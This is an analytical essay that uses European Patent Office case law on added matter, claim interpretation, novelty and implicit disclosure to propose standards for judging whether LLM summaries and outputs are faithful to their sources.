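FaithBench had already tried to label the doubtful cases. Its "benign" label covers hallucinations that a reader would accept or even welcome, because logic, common sense or general knowledge of the world backs them up. Its "questionable" label covers cases where the "classification may differ depending on whom you ask". Ding and colleagues call both definitions subjective and hard to apply consistently. One document describes the 46th year of the Booker Prize without giving a date, and its summary adds the date 2014. All FaithBench's annotators marked that sentence as consistent with the source, although a reader can't work out the date without knowing when the prize began. The sentence about one player equalling the record with two holes-in-one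 is simply wrong, but one of four annotators chose "benign" and two chose "questionable".

The criticism seems right, and the "benign" definition has another fault. It groups sentences that follow logically from the source, which are faithful under almost any definition, with sentences that are true for unrelated reasons. It then makes the label depend on whether the reader minds.

But Out-Dependent is also too broad for an added-matter test. The definition requires only that E and D together entail the sentence, so D need not contribute anything. If a model inserts a real farmers' market into a hotel review, that sentence is Out-Dependent, and so is the one about the Masters. Patent law would treat them differently. Knowing what a green jacket means helps a reader understand words that are in the report, and if the chosen reader follows golf, "won the Masters six times" is probably derivable.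 Knowing about the market doesn't help a reader understand anything in the review. The Booker example is less clear, but it looks more like an addition because dating the prize requires a founding year that the article doesn't give. Another summary describes an explosion in July 2013 as the factory's "last", which is new information on any view, because a reader could confirm it only by knowing that there were no later explosions.

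The two annotators used a search engine, which widens E well beyond common general knowledge, because a web search can confirm an obscure fact as easily as a familiar one. An evaluator who wants to use the patent approach should describe the reader in the instructions. For sports reports, the reader could be someone who knows the main tournaments and their customs but not the players' records. The description will be somewhat arbitrary, but annotators who disagree about a sentence will then have the same reader in mind.

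### Whether a chatbot can stand in for the reader

One apparent way round the problem is to ask an LLM judge what a competent reader would understand. Rieter, a patent owner, relied on ChatGPT's answers about how to read a patent claim in the EPO case *T 1193/23* (2025), a dispute with Saurer, which also makes spinning machinery. According to Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person*, Rieter read some of the answers aloud at the hearing but filed neither the full answers nor the questions, so the Board could not take them into account.

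The Board added that the answers were irrelevant anyway, because interpretation depends on the skilled person's understanding. Under the narrower wording of the headnote, which Kangxin's *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art* gives in English, the growing use of chatbots does not by itself justify assuming that an answer reflects that understanding. The user doesn't know the training data, and the answer can change with the context and the exact wording of the question. The Board wanted expert evidence instead. IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* records that the Board then revoked the patent. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* reports that another Board took the same view in T 206/22.

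epi Information's *Generative AI and the problem solution approach*, an article for European patent attorneys, adds that a chatbot's knowledge has no fixed date. It also makes a more theoretical objection, in the context of deciding whether an invention is obvious: the skilled person is a legal fiction, and questioning a real tool introduces an experiment into what should be a conceptual analysis.

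Most of these objections apply to LLM judges. A judge that learned about the Masters in training may accept the sentence about Nicklaus even though the report never mentions the tournament. The detectors tend to call Out-Dependent sentences faithful, which looks like the same mistake. The missing date matters too, since a judge trained after April 2025 may accept that six men have completed the grand slam. As for wording, FACTS Grounding found that different judge models did best with different rubrics. Rieter's procedural failure is the easiest to avoid, because an evaluator can store the complete prompt, source, output and verdict for every decision.

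The theoretical objection is weaker here. Rieter offered the chatbot's answers as evidence of what a reader would understand, without showing that real readers would agree. An evaluator can have suitable people label a sample and measure how often the judge agrees with them, which gives the judge a known error rate. But the evaluator should not define support as whatever the judge accepts, because that would leave nothing to measure the judge against.

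### What the amended text means

An examiner also must know what an amended patent claim means before comparing it with the application as filed. Some EPO Boards used to consult the description only if the claim was unclear when read alone, while others always consulted it. The Enlarged Board settled this in *G 0001/24* on 18 June 2025.

The case concerned a Philip Morris patent on a heated tobacco product containing a "gathered sheet" of tobacco material. If the term had its usual meaning in the field, the product was arguably new. The opponent, Yunnan Tobacco, argued that the description gave the term a broader meaning, which also covered something already known. The Enlarged Board held that interpretation starts with the patent claims, but that the reader must always consult the description and drawings too. One reason was consistency with the courts that later deal with the same patents.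 Another was that deciding that wording is clear already involves interpreting it, so clarity can't be used to decide whether interpretation is needed.

G 1/24 dealt with patentability, mainly whether an invention is new and not obvious. It did not address added matter or settle how far the description may change the result, and the steel case depends on both points.

In the original patent claims, the ratio of titanium to nitrogen was expressly a weight ratio above 3.42. In the granted version, the words about weight had gone, leaving a ratio "in excess of 3.42". POSCO argued that this could now also mean a molar ratio, which compares numbers of atoms. The conversion is:

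weight ratio = molar ratio × (atomic weight of titanium ÷ atomic weight of nitrogen)

= molar ratio × (47.87 ÷ 14.01) ≈ molar ratio × 3.42

A weight ratio of 3.42 is therefore a molar ratio of about 1, or one titanium atom for each nitrogen atom. A molar ratio of 3.42 is a weight ratio of 3.42 × 3.42, or about 11.7. A steel with 0.005% nitrogen and 0.03% titanium by weight has a weight ratio of 6 and a molar ratio of about 1.75, so it satisfies the limit only if the limit is by weight.

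Every steel above the molar limit is also above the weight limit, so the molar reading covers fewer steels. The molar reading would still be added matter, because a reader of the original learns nothing about a threshold at 11.7.

### The three readings in the steel case

The EPO Board found that most earlier decisions were reached by first interpreting the amended patent claim and then comparing the result with the application as filed. The decisions differ on the first step, and the Board worked through the consequences of three approaches.

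Some Boards use the description only to identify the technical field and, from that, the skilled person. Every reading of the patent claim that makes technical sense to that person then needs support in the application as filed. A molar ratio makes technical sense but has no support, so the amendment adds matter. A Board took a similar approach to novelty in T 2027/23. It used the description to define the skilled reader and refused a narrow interpretation, according to the EPO's *Abstract on Article 069 EPC for the decision T2027/23 of 30.06.2025*.

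Most Boards go further and use the description to rule out readings that conflict with its technical content, but not to add a restriction that the patent claim lacks. According to the description, the titanium is there to stop boron from combining with nitrogen. A molar ratio above 3.42 means more titanium than that strictly requires, but the titanium still serves its purpose, so this approach doesn't exclude such a ratio and the amendment fails again.

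Other Boards read the patent claims, description and drawings together and look for the meaning of the whole. The description gives the ratio only by weight and uses the same number, and 3.42 by weight is exactly the theoretical minimum for binding the nitrogen. On this approach, the limit is by weight and the application as filed discloses it, so the amendment is allowable.

The Board referred the choice between them to the Enlarged Board as G 1/26, in a decision dated 3 February 2026 and published that June. The EPO's *Communication from the Enlarged Board of Appeal concerning case G 1/26* (2026) sets out the questions, which include whether a feature found only in the description can ever narrow a patent claim. Another is whether an added-matter check must cover every reading that makes technical sense when the claim is read alone, or only the readings that emerge from the patent as a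 whole.

G 1/26 was still pending in early December 2026, after the period for outside statements ended on 30 November. Examiners continue to apply the existing Guidelines, according to the EPO's *New referral G 1/26*. The Enlarged Board may not answer the main questions, because the referral also asks whether a Board can refer a point before it has dealt with the other objections to a patent. The steel patent faces several such objections, which might defeat it whatever the ratio means.

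The disagreement can be stated in terms that also apply to model output. Let I(s) be the set of readings of a statement s that remain open after interpretation, and let D be the source. A strict evaluator passes s only if D supports every reading in I(s). The three approaches differ mostly in how far they let context narrow I(s) before that check. In the steel case, I(s) contains at least two readings under the first two approaches and one under the third.

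An evaluator can choose without waiting for the Enlarged Board, but one difference between patents and summaries affects the choice. The description that clarifies the steel patent's ratio is part of the granted patent, largely carried over from the application, so anyone who reads the patent can find the missing unit. A two-sentence summary that gives a ratio above 3.42 usually has no such passage. An evaluator who uses the source to interpret the summary will fill in the unit and miss the omission. The equivalent of reading the patent as a whole is reading the whole output without consulting the source. Annotators working under Attributable to Identified Sources do this when they first judge whether an output is understandable.

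Reading the whole output also catches changes in meaning caused by deletions. In the earlier decision T 1239/03, which the EPO Board discusses, a patent claim gave a percentage without saying whether it was by weight or by moles. Two examples in the description pointed to moles. The applicant could not delete them, because a skilled person would then tend to read the figure as weight percent, which the original did not support. *New referral on claim interpretation and relevance of G1/24 to added matter* (an article on the patent blog IPKat) mentions cases in which the loss of one comma added matter, even though the resulting claim no longer fitted the rest of the text. Summarizing is largely deletion, so an evaluator should expect the same effect in summaries.

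### Pronouns, missing context and rewritten statements

Model evaluators encounter the problem mainly with pronouns. Yin and colleagues describe a response that introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and recommends "the former" for photography. The next sentence is "Its body is made of titanium." Their verifier, ContextCheck, receives the source and all the preceding sentences of the response. It resolves "its" to the Stellar Pro, then checks the specifications, which list a titanium body. This resembles the two-step approach in patent law, interpretation followed by comparison. The preceding sentences help establish what the statement means, but they don't count as evidence that it is true.

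The extra context helps considerably. On three test sets of sentences that depend on earlier ones, ContextCheck beat the strongest comparable verifier by more than 10 points of Macro F1, compared with less than one point on ordinary single sentences. For two of those three test sets, however, Yin and colleagues kept only the sentences on which four language models agreed about the label. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably removes many of the sentences that reasonable readers would interpret differently, which are the kind at issue in the steel case.

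ContextCheck also interprets statements with access to the source. Suppose the response omitted the recommendation and went straight from the two phone names to "Its body is made of titanium." A verifier with the specifications can work out that "its" refers to the Stellar Pro, because the other phone has an aluminium body, but a customer who has only the response can't. To avoid this, an evaluator could have one model call interpret the statement without the source and a second call check the result. This uses more compute, and it only works if the first call is allowed to answer that the statement is ambiguous.

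ContextCheck also looks only at earlier sentences, so it won't apply a later note to the sentences above it. If a technical summary ends with a note that all ratios are by weight, a reader of the whole summary will apply the note to everything above it, as a reader of a patent would.

The usual alternative is to rewrite each statement so that it stands alone, for example as "The Stellar Pro's body is made of titanium", and then check the rewritten version. Evaluators who split outputs into single statements often need this step because the statements lose their context. Yin and colleagues object that rewriting adds cost and inconsistencies, and that the results depend heavily on how the evaluator splits the text.

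A rewriter can repair the output before it is checked. If it turns "the ratio must exceed 3.42" into "the weight ratio of titanium to nitrogen must exceed 3.42", it has added the disputed word "weight", and the check will pass a statement the model never made. Restricting the rewriter to sentences that look unclear doesn't solve this. The original sentence contains no pronoun and looks complete, so a filter will probably leave it alone and the judge will assume a unit without saying so. The Enlarged Board's reasoning in G 1/24 applies here too, because deciding that a sentence is clear already involves interpreting it.

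If a sentence is still ambiguous after a reading of the whole output, the strict rule seems the better default where users won't see the source. Under that rule, the sentence passes only if the source supports every sensible reading. Fewer than 1% of VeriGray's sentences are Ambiguous, which suggests that the rule would affect few sentences in news summaries. It would probably affect more in technical material full of percentages and ratios, though an unclear unit also does more damage there. In G 1/24 the Enlarged Board said that the correct response to an unclear patent claim is to amend it, and a developer can likewise have the model restate the sentence with its unit. Evaluators have to keep the original wording with any rewritten version, so that a reviewer can tell whether "by weight" came from the model or from the rewriter.

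## Finding what is new in the output: the novelty test

After settling what a statement means, an evaluator has to find what it adds to the source. To find what an amendment adds to a patent application, the EPO's Boards of Appeal at first borrowed a method from the law on novelty. Only new inventions can get a patent, so examiners already compared patent claims with earlier documents to decide whether a document disclosed the same thing. The novelty test replaces the earlier document with the application as filed. An amendment adds matter if the content it creates would be new compared with that application.

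The test works well for added details, but if applied carelessly, it misses changes from a specific term to a general one. Metrics based on entailment miss these changes for much the same reason.

### The lead alloy case

The EPO decision *T 0201/83 (Lead alloys)* (1984) set out the test in a case about lead for batteries. The applicant had found that a trace of magnesium stops calcium from burning off while the lead is molten. The original application put the calcium content at 100 to 900 parts per million (ppm). To avoid alloys already known, the applicant raised the lower limit to 690 ppm, the calcium content of one example melt. The examining division refused the application because the range from 690 to 900 ppm had "some character of novelty" within the original range.

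The Board accepted the method but not the result. It called the added-matter test "basically a novelty test", under which an amendment must not generate new subject-matter, and noted that narrowing a patent claim can add matter just as broadening it can. But it allowed the new range. A skilled person would see that the calcium figure did not depend closely on how much magnesium and tin the same melt contained, and could therefore recognise 690 ppm as a possible limit. (Lifting one feature out of an example is a form of intermediate generalisation, and it often fails.)

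The Board also made the reverse comparison and found that the amended text would not destroy the novelty of any later invention that would have been new over the original text.

### The error about general terms

Novelty law treats specific and general terms differently. If an earlier document describes a bracket held by a nail, nobody can later patent brackets held by fasteners in general, because the claim would cover something already public. But a document that mentions only fasteners in general does not stop someone from patenting a bracket held by a specific, unusual fastener.

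General Motors tried to use this difference in the EPO's *T 0194/84 (Cellulose fibres)* (1988). Its application described a nickel-zinc battery in which natural cellulose fibres, such as wood fibres, bind the zinc particles of an electrode and keep them wet. General Motors wanted to replace "natural cellulose" with "cellulose fibres" of comparable absorbency, which would also cover rayon, a fibre made from regenerated cellulose. It argued that the original application would destroy the novelty of the broader claim, so the claim contained nothing new and the amendment was allowable.

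The Board replied that the argument would make every generalisation and every deletion of a feature allowable. An examiner must test the change in content, which the Board defined as "the amended content minus the original content":

new content = content of the amended text − content of the original text

Subtracting the natural cellulose fibres in the original application from the cellulose fibres in the amended one leaves all other cellulose fibres. The original did not disclose those, so they were new and the amendment failed. The Board confirmed this by imagining a later patent claim to cellulose fibres other than natural ones. The amended application would destroy that claim's novelty, but the original would not.

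Before subtracting anything, the Board had to decide what the original application contained. One passage mentioned "stable, reinforcing and hydrophilic fibres" without saying that they were natural. The Board read it together with the rest of the description, which referred repeatedly to natural fibres, and treated it as an introduction that the later text made more specific. General Motors also argued that a skilled person would know that similar fibres would work equally well. But the application did not specify how well a fibre had to carry liquid, and it stated that nobody completely understood why natural cellulose worked. The Board thought that if the application implied anything, it was that using natural fibres mattered.

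The condition about absorbency did not make the amendment allowable either. It still permitted some fibres that were not natural cellulose, and the original application had never mentioned absorbency, so the condition itself looked like added matter. The Board ordered the grant of a patent limited to natural cellulose.

De Lange, a contributor to the European patent attorneys' journal, explains the error in *Novelty, added subject-matter, and the 'gold standard'*. The novelty and added-matter tests both start by interpreting the patent claim and working out what the document discloses, but they then compare the two differently. For novelty, the examiner asks whether something the document discloses falls within the claim. For added matter, the examiner asks whether the document discloses the same subject-matter as the claim, neither broader nor narrower. For example, natural cellulose falls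 within a claim to "cellulose fibres" but is not the same subject-matter.

### From a nail to a fastener

A smaller, invented example can be used to compare the legal tests with entailment. Suppose an application describes a bracket fixed to a wall with a nail, and the applicant changes "nail" to "fastener". Another applicant starts with "fastener" and changes it to "nail".

| Change | Entailment | Misapplied novelty test | Corrected novelty test |
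|---|---|---|---|
| "Nail" to "fastener" | Supported | Allowed | Added matter |
| "Fastener" to "nail" | Not supported | Not allowed | Added matter |

Any bracket held by a nail is held by a fastener, so "nail" entails "fastener". The reverse is not true, because the fastener might be a screw.

The misapplied novelty test gives the same answers. If an amendment broadens "nail" to "fastener", the patent claim is not novel over the original, because a nail is a fastener, and the examiner finds nothing new. A general reference to fasteners does not disclose a nail, so if the amendment instead narrows "fastener" to "nail", the claim is novel and the examiner objects.

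Changing "nail" to "fastener" fails the corrected test, and so does changing "fastener" to "nail", but set subtraction explains only the first failure. Subtracting nails from fasteners leaves screws, bolts and all other fasteners, none of which the application disclosed. Subtracting fasteners from nails leaves nothing, because every nail is a fastener, but the change still tells the reader which fastener to use. The subtraction therefore has to apply to the information in the two texts, including what they imply, and not just to the things their words cover.

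K's Law, a blog about EPO decisions, uses a class of active substances to illustrate narrowing and broadening. An application names the class and lists its first five members, and the applicant then narrows it to the twenty-seventh. The ordinary novelty test detects this addition, but it would miss the addition if the application had named only the twenty-seventh substance and the applicant had broadened it to the class. The blog concludes that an amendment that fails the test adds matter, while one that passes may still do so.

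The ordinary test can also fail to detect the addition of an unstated property. In an example of de Lange's, a document describes a compound and how to make it, but not one of the compound's properties. The document still destroys the novelty of a patent claim to any compound with that property. But an applicant who wrote the property into the document would be adding technical information, unless the document already implied it. A model makes the same kind of addition when its summary of a leaflet that names a drug includes a real side effect that the leaflet doesn't mention.

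Most current faithfulness metrics would not flag the change from "nail" to "fastener". VeriGray's labels and the strict FACTS Grounding rubric count a statement as supported if the source entails it, and the sentence about the nail entails the one about the fastener. Splitting the output into single statements would not catch the change, because "a fastener holds the bracket" is already a single statement. Annotators using Attributable to Identified Sources would probably also accept "according to the source, a fastener holds the bracket", though they could object under their instruction to reject misleading wording.

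### Why the Boards moved away from the test

The correction made the novelty test accurate but largely redundant. To subtract the original content, an examiner must already know what a skilled person would derive from the original, which is what the examiner has to determine under the gold standard. Later Boards increasingly applied the gold standard directly.

*1.3.7 Novelty test*, a chapter of the EPO's case-law digest, records how the Boards' view of the test changed. In T 177/86, a Board called the test "not very useful" for deciding whether an applicant may broaden a patent claim. The Board in T 187/91 accepted that novelty and added matter are closely related concepts but said the rules have different purposes. An older edition, *CLR II E 1.3.7 Novelty test*, also includes T 118/89, in which the Board saw no need for new or modified novelty tests because an examiner can simply compare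 the claims with the original disclosure.

The clearest criticism of the novelty test came in the EPO's *T 0288/92 (Herbicides/SCHERING)* (1993), where the Board considered the questions the test raises hypothetical and therefore irrelevant. The applicant argued that its amendment only limited the original patent claim. According to the EPO's *1.3.6 Criteria not relevant for assessing compliance with Article 123(2) EPC*, the Board rejected this because an examiner must ask whether a skilled person would have derived the information from the application, not compare how much the old and new claims cover. Changing "fastener" to "nail" fails for the same reason, even though "nail" covers less.

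This criticism also applies to prompts for LLM judges. An evaluator could ask a judge whether the source would destroy the novelty of an imaginary patent claim based on the output, but the judge would then have to get two comparisons right. It is simpler to ask what a reader learns from the output that they could not derive from the source.

In T 873/94, a Board held that the novelty test was inappropriate even for amendments that add a limiting feature, where it had worked best. In the later decision T 2537/10, a Board considered the test no longer relevant to added matter.

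Other Boards continued to use the novelty test. *Article 123(2) EPC, Recent Case Law and a Chessboard* (Köster, 2012) cites T 1374/07, in which an applicant picked two items from a list of eight. The Board treated this as a choice from two lists, found the resulting pair new and objected. Köster also cites T 60/03, in which the Board kept the test only as an aid. This seems the most sensible position. An evaluator can use the test to identify what might be new, then decide separately whether the source supports it.

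The test also remains in the EPO's instructions to examiners. Under *GL H V 3.2 Inclusion of additional features*, a section of the Guidelines for Examination, an applicant may not add a feature if the resulting combination is novel over the application as originally filed. The current Guidelines came into force on 1 April 2026 (Reddie & Grose, *Updated EPO Guidelines come into force on 1 April 2026*). The section is still in the EPO's table of contents and is not on the EPO's list of 2026 changes, so it presumably still contains the novelty test. The instruction applies only to added features, so it avoids the error in the General Motors argument.

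### One concept of disclosure

In G 2/10, the Enlarged Board repeated that an amendment may not create novel subject-matter. It also called for a single concept of disclosure for novelty, added matter and priority (an applicant's right to rely on the date of an earlier application). Otherwise, the same sentence could disclose a nail when an examiner cites it against somebody else's application, but not when its own author relies on it to amend.

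De Lange reconciles the decisions by keeping the concept of disclosure the same and letting the final comparison differ, which does not bring back the misapplied test. In his example, a document gives a range of 1 to 100. Under the practice at the time, a later patent claim to 2 to 99 was not new, because that range was neither narrow nor far enough from the ends of the known one. But an applicant whose own application gave only 1 to 100 could not amend it to 2 to 99, because the application did not disclose those limits.

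EPO examiners, who once borrowed the novelty test to find added matter, now use the gold standard to help decide novelty. Mondaq's *Rethinking the novelty of selection inventions* describes T 1688/20, a case about a paint sprayer for car bodies that twists air through an angle of 56 to 59 degrees. An earlier document disclosed 50 to 60 degrees. The Board departed from the Guidelines' special tests for such ranges, and in 2026 the EPO changed its examination practice to include a reference to the gold standard.

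Applying one concept of disclosure to model evaluation means that "supported" should mean the same thing wherever an evaluator uses it. If a sentence in a report is too vague to support a model's statement, it should also be too vague to prove that another model left that statement out. An evaluator who uses a generous standard for omissions and a strict one for additions will penalise models for some content whether they include it or leave it out.

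### Reports and rules

The corrected test seems too strict for much of what models write. Suppose a source says that a builder fixed a shelf with a nail, and a model writes that the builder used a fastener. The model's statement is true to the source but less detailed. A claim that any fastener will do would add new information, but the model has not made that claim.

A patent claim defines a class, while the model's sentence reports what happened on one occasion. A claim to a bracket held by a fastener covers every such bracket, whether the fastener is a nail, a screw or a bolt.

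The difference is visible in logical notation, where ∃x means "there is at least one x", ∀x means "for every x", and ⊨ and ⊭ again mean "entails" and "does not entail".

∃x (x is a nail and x held the shelf) ⊨ ∃x (x is a fastener and x held the shelf)

∀x (if x is a nail, x is suitable) ⊭ ∀x (if x is a fastener, x is suitable)

Entailment therefore handles general rules correctly if the checker recognises them as rules. But ordinary sentences often don't show whether they state a general rule or describe a particular case. "The bracket is fixed with a fastener" could describe one bracket in a photograph or be an instruction for installing every bracket.

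Instructions are harder still, because they are neither true nor false. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a version of this problem in 1941. If someone has posted a letter, it is true that they have posted it or burned it. By that reasoning, the command "post the letter" should entail "post the letter or burn it", but someone given the second command would think that burning the letter was acceptable. Similarly, anyone who uses a nail has used a fastener, but "use a fastener" gives the reader a choice that "use a nail" did not.

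| Source | Output | Entailment | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nail held the shelf. | A fastener held the shelf. | Supported | Nothing new |
| Use a nail. | Use a fastener. | Likely to pass if the checker treats it as a report | Screws and bolts are acceptable |
| A fastener held the shelf. | A nail held the shelf. | Not supported | The type of fastener |
| Any fastener will do. | A nail will do. | Supported | One example of what the source allows |

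Patent law is stricter about the last pair than most evaluators need to be. An examiner could object that the application never singled out a nail, as with the twenty-seventh substance on the blog. But a user who follows the model's advice stays within what the source permits. The output is a problem only if it presents the nail as a requirement.

English patent law distinguishes between what a patent claim covers and what it discloses. A claim to a bracket held by a "fastener" covers a bracket held by a screw, but it doesn't disclose screws in particular. The Kluwer Patent Blog reports a similar point from a case about a divisional application. A claim is not inadmissible merely because it covers something that the earlier application did not specifically disclose. The test is whether the earlier application directly and unambiguously disclosed the amendment.

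The cellulose decision is consistent with the distinction between coverage and disclosure, even though the Board described the new content as the additional fibres that the patent claim covered. The Board had already found that the application did not teach, even by implication, that fibres other than natural cellulose would work. Readers would have learned this from the broader wording, so the amendment fails whether an examiner looks at coverage or disclosure.

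Under this distinction, the report that the builder of the shelf used a fastener passes the test. The word "fastener" covers screws, but a reader doesn't learn from the report that a screw held the shelf or could have held it. The instruction to use a fastener fails because a reader learns from it that the choice of fastener is open.

The corrected test therefore suits outputs that people will apply to new cases, mainly instructions, specifications and general rules. If a medicine leaflet says to take a tablet with water, a summary that says "with a drink" may lead someone to take it with alcohol. If a company's policy is to refund train fares, a chatbot that says the company refunds travel costs may lead an employee to book a taxi. Either statement could easily pass an entailment checker, because water is a drink and a train fare is a travel cost.

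For news summaries, meeting notes and other accounts of particular events, entailment is usually the better standard for judging a change to a more general term. A summary has to replace some details with general terms, and an evaluator who treated each replacement as added matter would fail most good summaries. If an article says that a storm closed 14 schools, a summary that says "the storm closed several schools" omits the exact number but is still entailed by the article.

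The evaluator has to choose the standard based on how readers will use the output, because grammar is an unreliable guide. "The doctor treated the infection with an antibiotic" is an acceptable summary of a case in which the doctor used amoxicillin. In a treatment guide, a reader could take the same sentence to mean that any antibiotic is suitable. When both uses are likely, the stricter test is safer, and meeting it usually adds little length. For example, "amoxicillin" is no longer than "an antibiotic".

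## Separating implied content from plausible inference

Some statements in an output that don't appear in the source are new only in wording. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record that it began at two o'clock and lasted 90 minutes. If a summary gives the end time as half past three, that time appears nowhere in the minutes, but no reader of them would doubt it. If the summary describes the members as tired by the end, that is a guess, even if a good one. Patent examiners have to make the same distinction when an applicant argues that the application contained a feature from the start without stating it.

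### What counts as implicit

Later Boards usually take their definition of implicit disclosure from the EPO's *T 0860/00 (Particulate detergent composition/UNILEVER)* (2004). *Implicit disclosure*, a chapter of the EPO's case-law digest, states that this definition covers whatever any skilled person would consider "necessarily implied" by the application as a whole, for example because of basic scientific laws. The chapter also cites T 823/96, which limits implicit disclosure to "a clear and unambiguous consequence of what is explicitly mentioned".

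The definition can also justify a deletion. In T 917/94, a Board allowed a feature to be omitted because two other features already defined it. Similarly, a summary that gives the length and width of a rectangular room can leave out the floor area without losing information.

Implicit content is easy to confuse with obvious content. In patent law, an invention is obvious if a skilled person could have reached it from what was already public without inventive effort. In T 329/99, cited in xepc.eu's *Subject-matter merely rendered obvious by the content of the application*, a Board explained that an application can make a variation obvious without disclosing it. Readers learn implicit content from the text itself, whereas an obvious variation is something they might think of after reading it. xepc.eu's *Results of reflection and imagination of the skilled person* cites T 89/00, in which the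 Board held that the reader's own thinking is not part of the original documents.

Novelty decisions help show where implied content ends, because the Enlarged Board wants the same concept of disclosure to apply to novelty and added matter. In T 583/01, which the EPO's digest includes in its chapter on implicit features, the Board called novelty a question of inevitability, not probability. Even a sensible reading of a document may not count as disclosed. In T 763/89, an opponent argued that a document that set no upper limit on the number of layers in a material really meant two or three, because further layers cost a lot and barely improve the image. The Board disagreed. A merely possible use is not enough either. In T 2387/13, an electrical transmission line that could have served as a sensor did not disclose a sensor.

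### Decisions on each side

In *T 1672/21* (2024), the EPO Board accepted one inference and rejected several others. The patent covered a process for making a plastic from ethylene and vinyl esters at very high pressure. Its owner had amended the main patent claim to specify a compressor with five or six stages, two or three of them in a booster compressor placed before the point where fresh gas enters. The application described this arrangement for an apparatus that also had two separators and both a high-pressure and a low-pressure line for recycling gas. The amended claim didn't mention the separators or recycling lines, but the owner argued that they were so common that the claim included them anyway.

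The Board accepted the argument for the low-pressure recycle line because the booster compressor came before the fresh gas and so presumably needed recycled gas to compress. It rejected the argument for the separators and the high-pressure line. The opponents had argued that the process could run without them, and the owner had not contradicted this. The Board found a textbook showing the usual set-up insufficient, because parts that are "common or even very common" are still not necessarily present. It put the burden of proof mainly on the owner and revoked the patent.

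In two novelty cases, Boards accepted inferences from drawings and physics. The first, reported by the blog Just Patent Law (2024), involved a frame that fixes a lens to a prism. The drawing showed the frame only in cross-section, so it could in theory have been two separate pieces. The Board found that reading unrealistic because the optical system was symmetrical, and held that the document implicitly disclosed a frame running all the way round the lens. In the second case (Just Patent Law, 2022), the document did not specify the relative orientation of two windings in an electrical machine, but with the opposite orientation their electromagnetic effects would have cancelled out.

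In *T 0598/12 (Tablets comprising ethinylestradiol and drospirenone)* (2013), the EPO reached the opposite conclusion. Drospirenone, a hormone in contraceptive tablets, dissolves poorly in water. The application described two ways to make it dissolve faster: grinding it into very fine particles, or dissolving it and spraying it onto an inert carrier. The patent owner's amended claim required at least 70% of a 3 mg dose to dissolve within 30 minutes, but did not specify how. It therefore also covered tablets that dissolved quickly only because of their other ingredients.

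The owner cited a review article and a handbook to show that formulators knew several other methods. The Board accepted that they did, but it refused to turn the examination into a "search for obvious alternatives". The application disclosed only tablets in which the hormone itself had a suitable form. The methods in the review were also not interchangeable, because their success depends on the drug. The owner pointed out that an English court had reached a favourable conclusion on added matter for the British part of the same patent, so the definition leaves room for disagreement.

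A reader can understand a new term even if the source didn't disclose it. In the EPO's *T 0210/08* (2010), the owner of a patent on making plastics in a gas-phase reactor had added that the process ran in a "non-condensed mode". The owner argued that a skilled person would know what this meant. The Board called this the wrong criterion, because the application never mentioned a condensed mode and so gave no basis for excluding one. An LLM judge could make the same mistake if it accepts an added technical term because the term makes sense in context.

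Models also tend to extend a finding to neighbouring cases, as patent applicants have tried to do. K's Law (2012) discusses T 1803/09, where an application reported results for one combination of two medical markers. The Board said that other combinations may have been "obvious to try", but that the application did not disclose them.

### Looking for a counter-reading

According to T 287/16, a feature is implicit only if the skilled person cannot conceive of any realistic alternative to it. An evaluator can turn this into a procedure:

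1. Write out the inference that leads from the source to the statement.
2. List every premise it needs, including any that seem too obvious to mention.
3. Mark each premise as source text, language, arithmetic or outside knowledge. Strike out any outside knowledge that the chosen reader would not have, or would not need in order to understand the source.
4. Look for one realistic reading on which the source and the remaining premises are true and the statement is false. If there is one, the statement is not implicit.

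Without the deletions in step 3, every well-known fact would pass, because it would be true under any reading of the source. The deletions exclude most of VeriGray's Out-Dependent sentences, which follow from the source only when combined with outside knowledge.

Let D be the source, K the outside knowledge that survives step 3, and s the statement. The procedure then differs from two more familiar standards as follows:

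- D entails s if s is true in every possible situation in which D is true.
- s is implicit in D if s is true in every realistic situation in which D and K are true.
- s is plausible if s is true in most of those realistic situations.

If 95% of battery-powered garden sensors used rechargeable batteries, an inference from "battery" to "rechargeable battery" would have about a 95% chance of being correct. That would pass almost any probability cut-off, but "rechargeable" still wouldn't be implicit in "battery".

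For a worked example, take this invented product note:

> The sensor has two stainless steel pins, each 12 cm long, which the user pushes into the soil. It passes a small current through the soil from one pin to the other and takes a reading every 15 minutes while it is switched on.

| Statement | Premises | Realistic counter-reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pin is 120 mm long. | Each pin is 12 cm long (source text). A centimetre is ten millimetres (language). 12 × 10 = 120 (arithmetic). | None | Implicit |
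| The pins conduct electricity. | A current passes from one pin to the other (source text). A current needs a conducting path (outside knowledge, needed to understand the measurement). | None | Implicit |
| The sensor takes 96 readings a day. | It takes one every 15 minutes while switched on (source text). A day has 24 hours (language). 24 × 60 ÷ 15 = 96 (arithmetic). Users leave it on all day (outside knowledge, and only an assumption). | A user switches it off at night. | Not implicit |
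| The manufacturer chose stainless steel because it doesn't rust. | The pins are stainless steel and go into soil (source text). Stainless steel resists rust (outside knowledge). This was the reason for the choice (outside knowledge, and only an assumption). | The manufacturer chose it for its strength or because a supplier had it in stock. | Not implicit |

Even a unit conversion can add content, since changing "12 cm" to "120.00 mm" implies a more precise measurement. In T 624/91, a Board read exact figures for the composition of an alloy as nominal values within a small range, because real batches vary. An evaluator should read most measurements the same way.

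The arithmetic for the 96 readings is correct, so a judge that checks only the calculation will accept the statement. Writing out the premises shows that the statement also depends on the sensor staying on. "Up to 96 readings a day" would pass because it doesn't depend on that.

The note gives no reason for choosing the steel. The explanation that it resists rust is the most tempting of the four because the facts behind it are true, but they show only that this would have been a good reason. In a case about laminated sheets described in Just Patent Law (2019), the owner argued that a non-woven fabric was not essential to the invention. The Board accepted that a reader who considered the fabric's purpose might conclude that another material would work, but that did not mean the application had disclosed one.

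The case law is less clear about long chains of reasoning. In T 782/16, a Board excluded the results of an intellectual process, "in particular a complex one", from implied content. But T 1456/14 concerned the ratio of a length to an area in a vacuum cleaner filter, and the earlier document didn't give the length. The Board held that it was enough to show that the length must have exceeded a value that already gave a ratio within the patent claim. It did not matter whether a reader would have noticed this unprompted.

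For model output, a reasonable compromise is to accept an inference that the chosen reader could follow once someone pointed it out. The model should show its working for longer derivations, even when they are valid, and for consequences that nobody could find by reading. Just Patent Law separates implicit content from inherent features, such as the exact product of a described experiment, which a chemist may be able to identify only by running the experiment.

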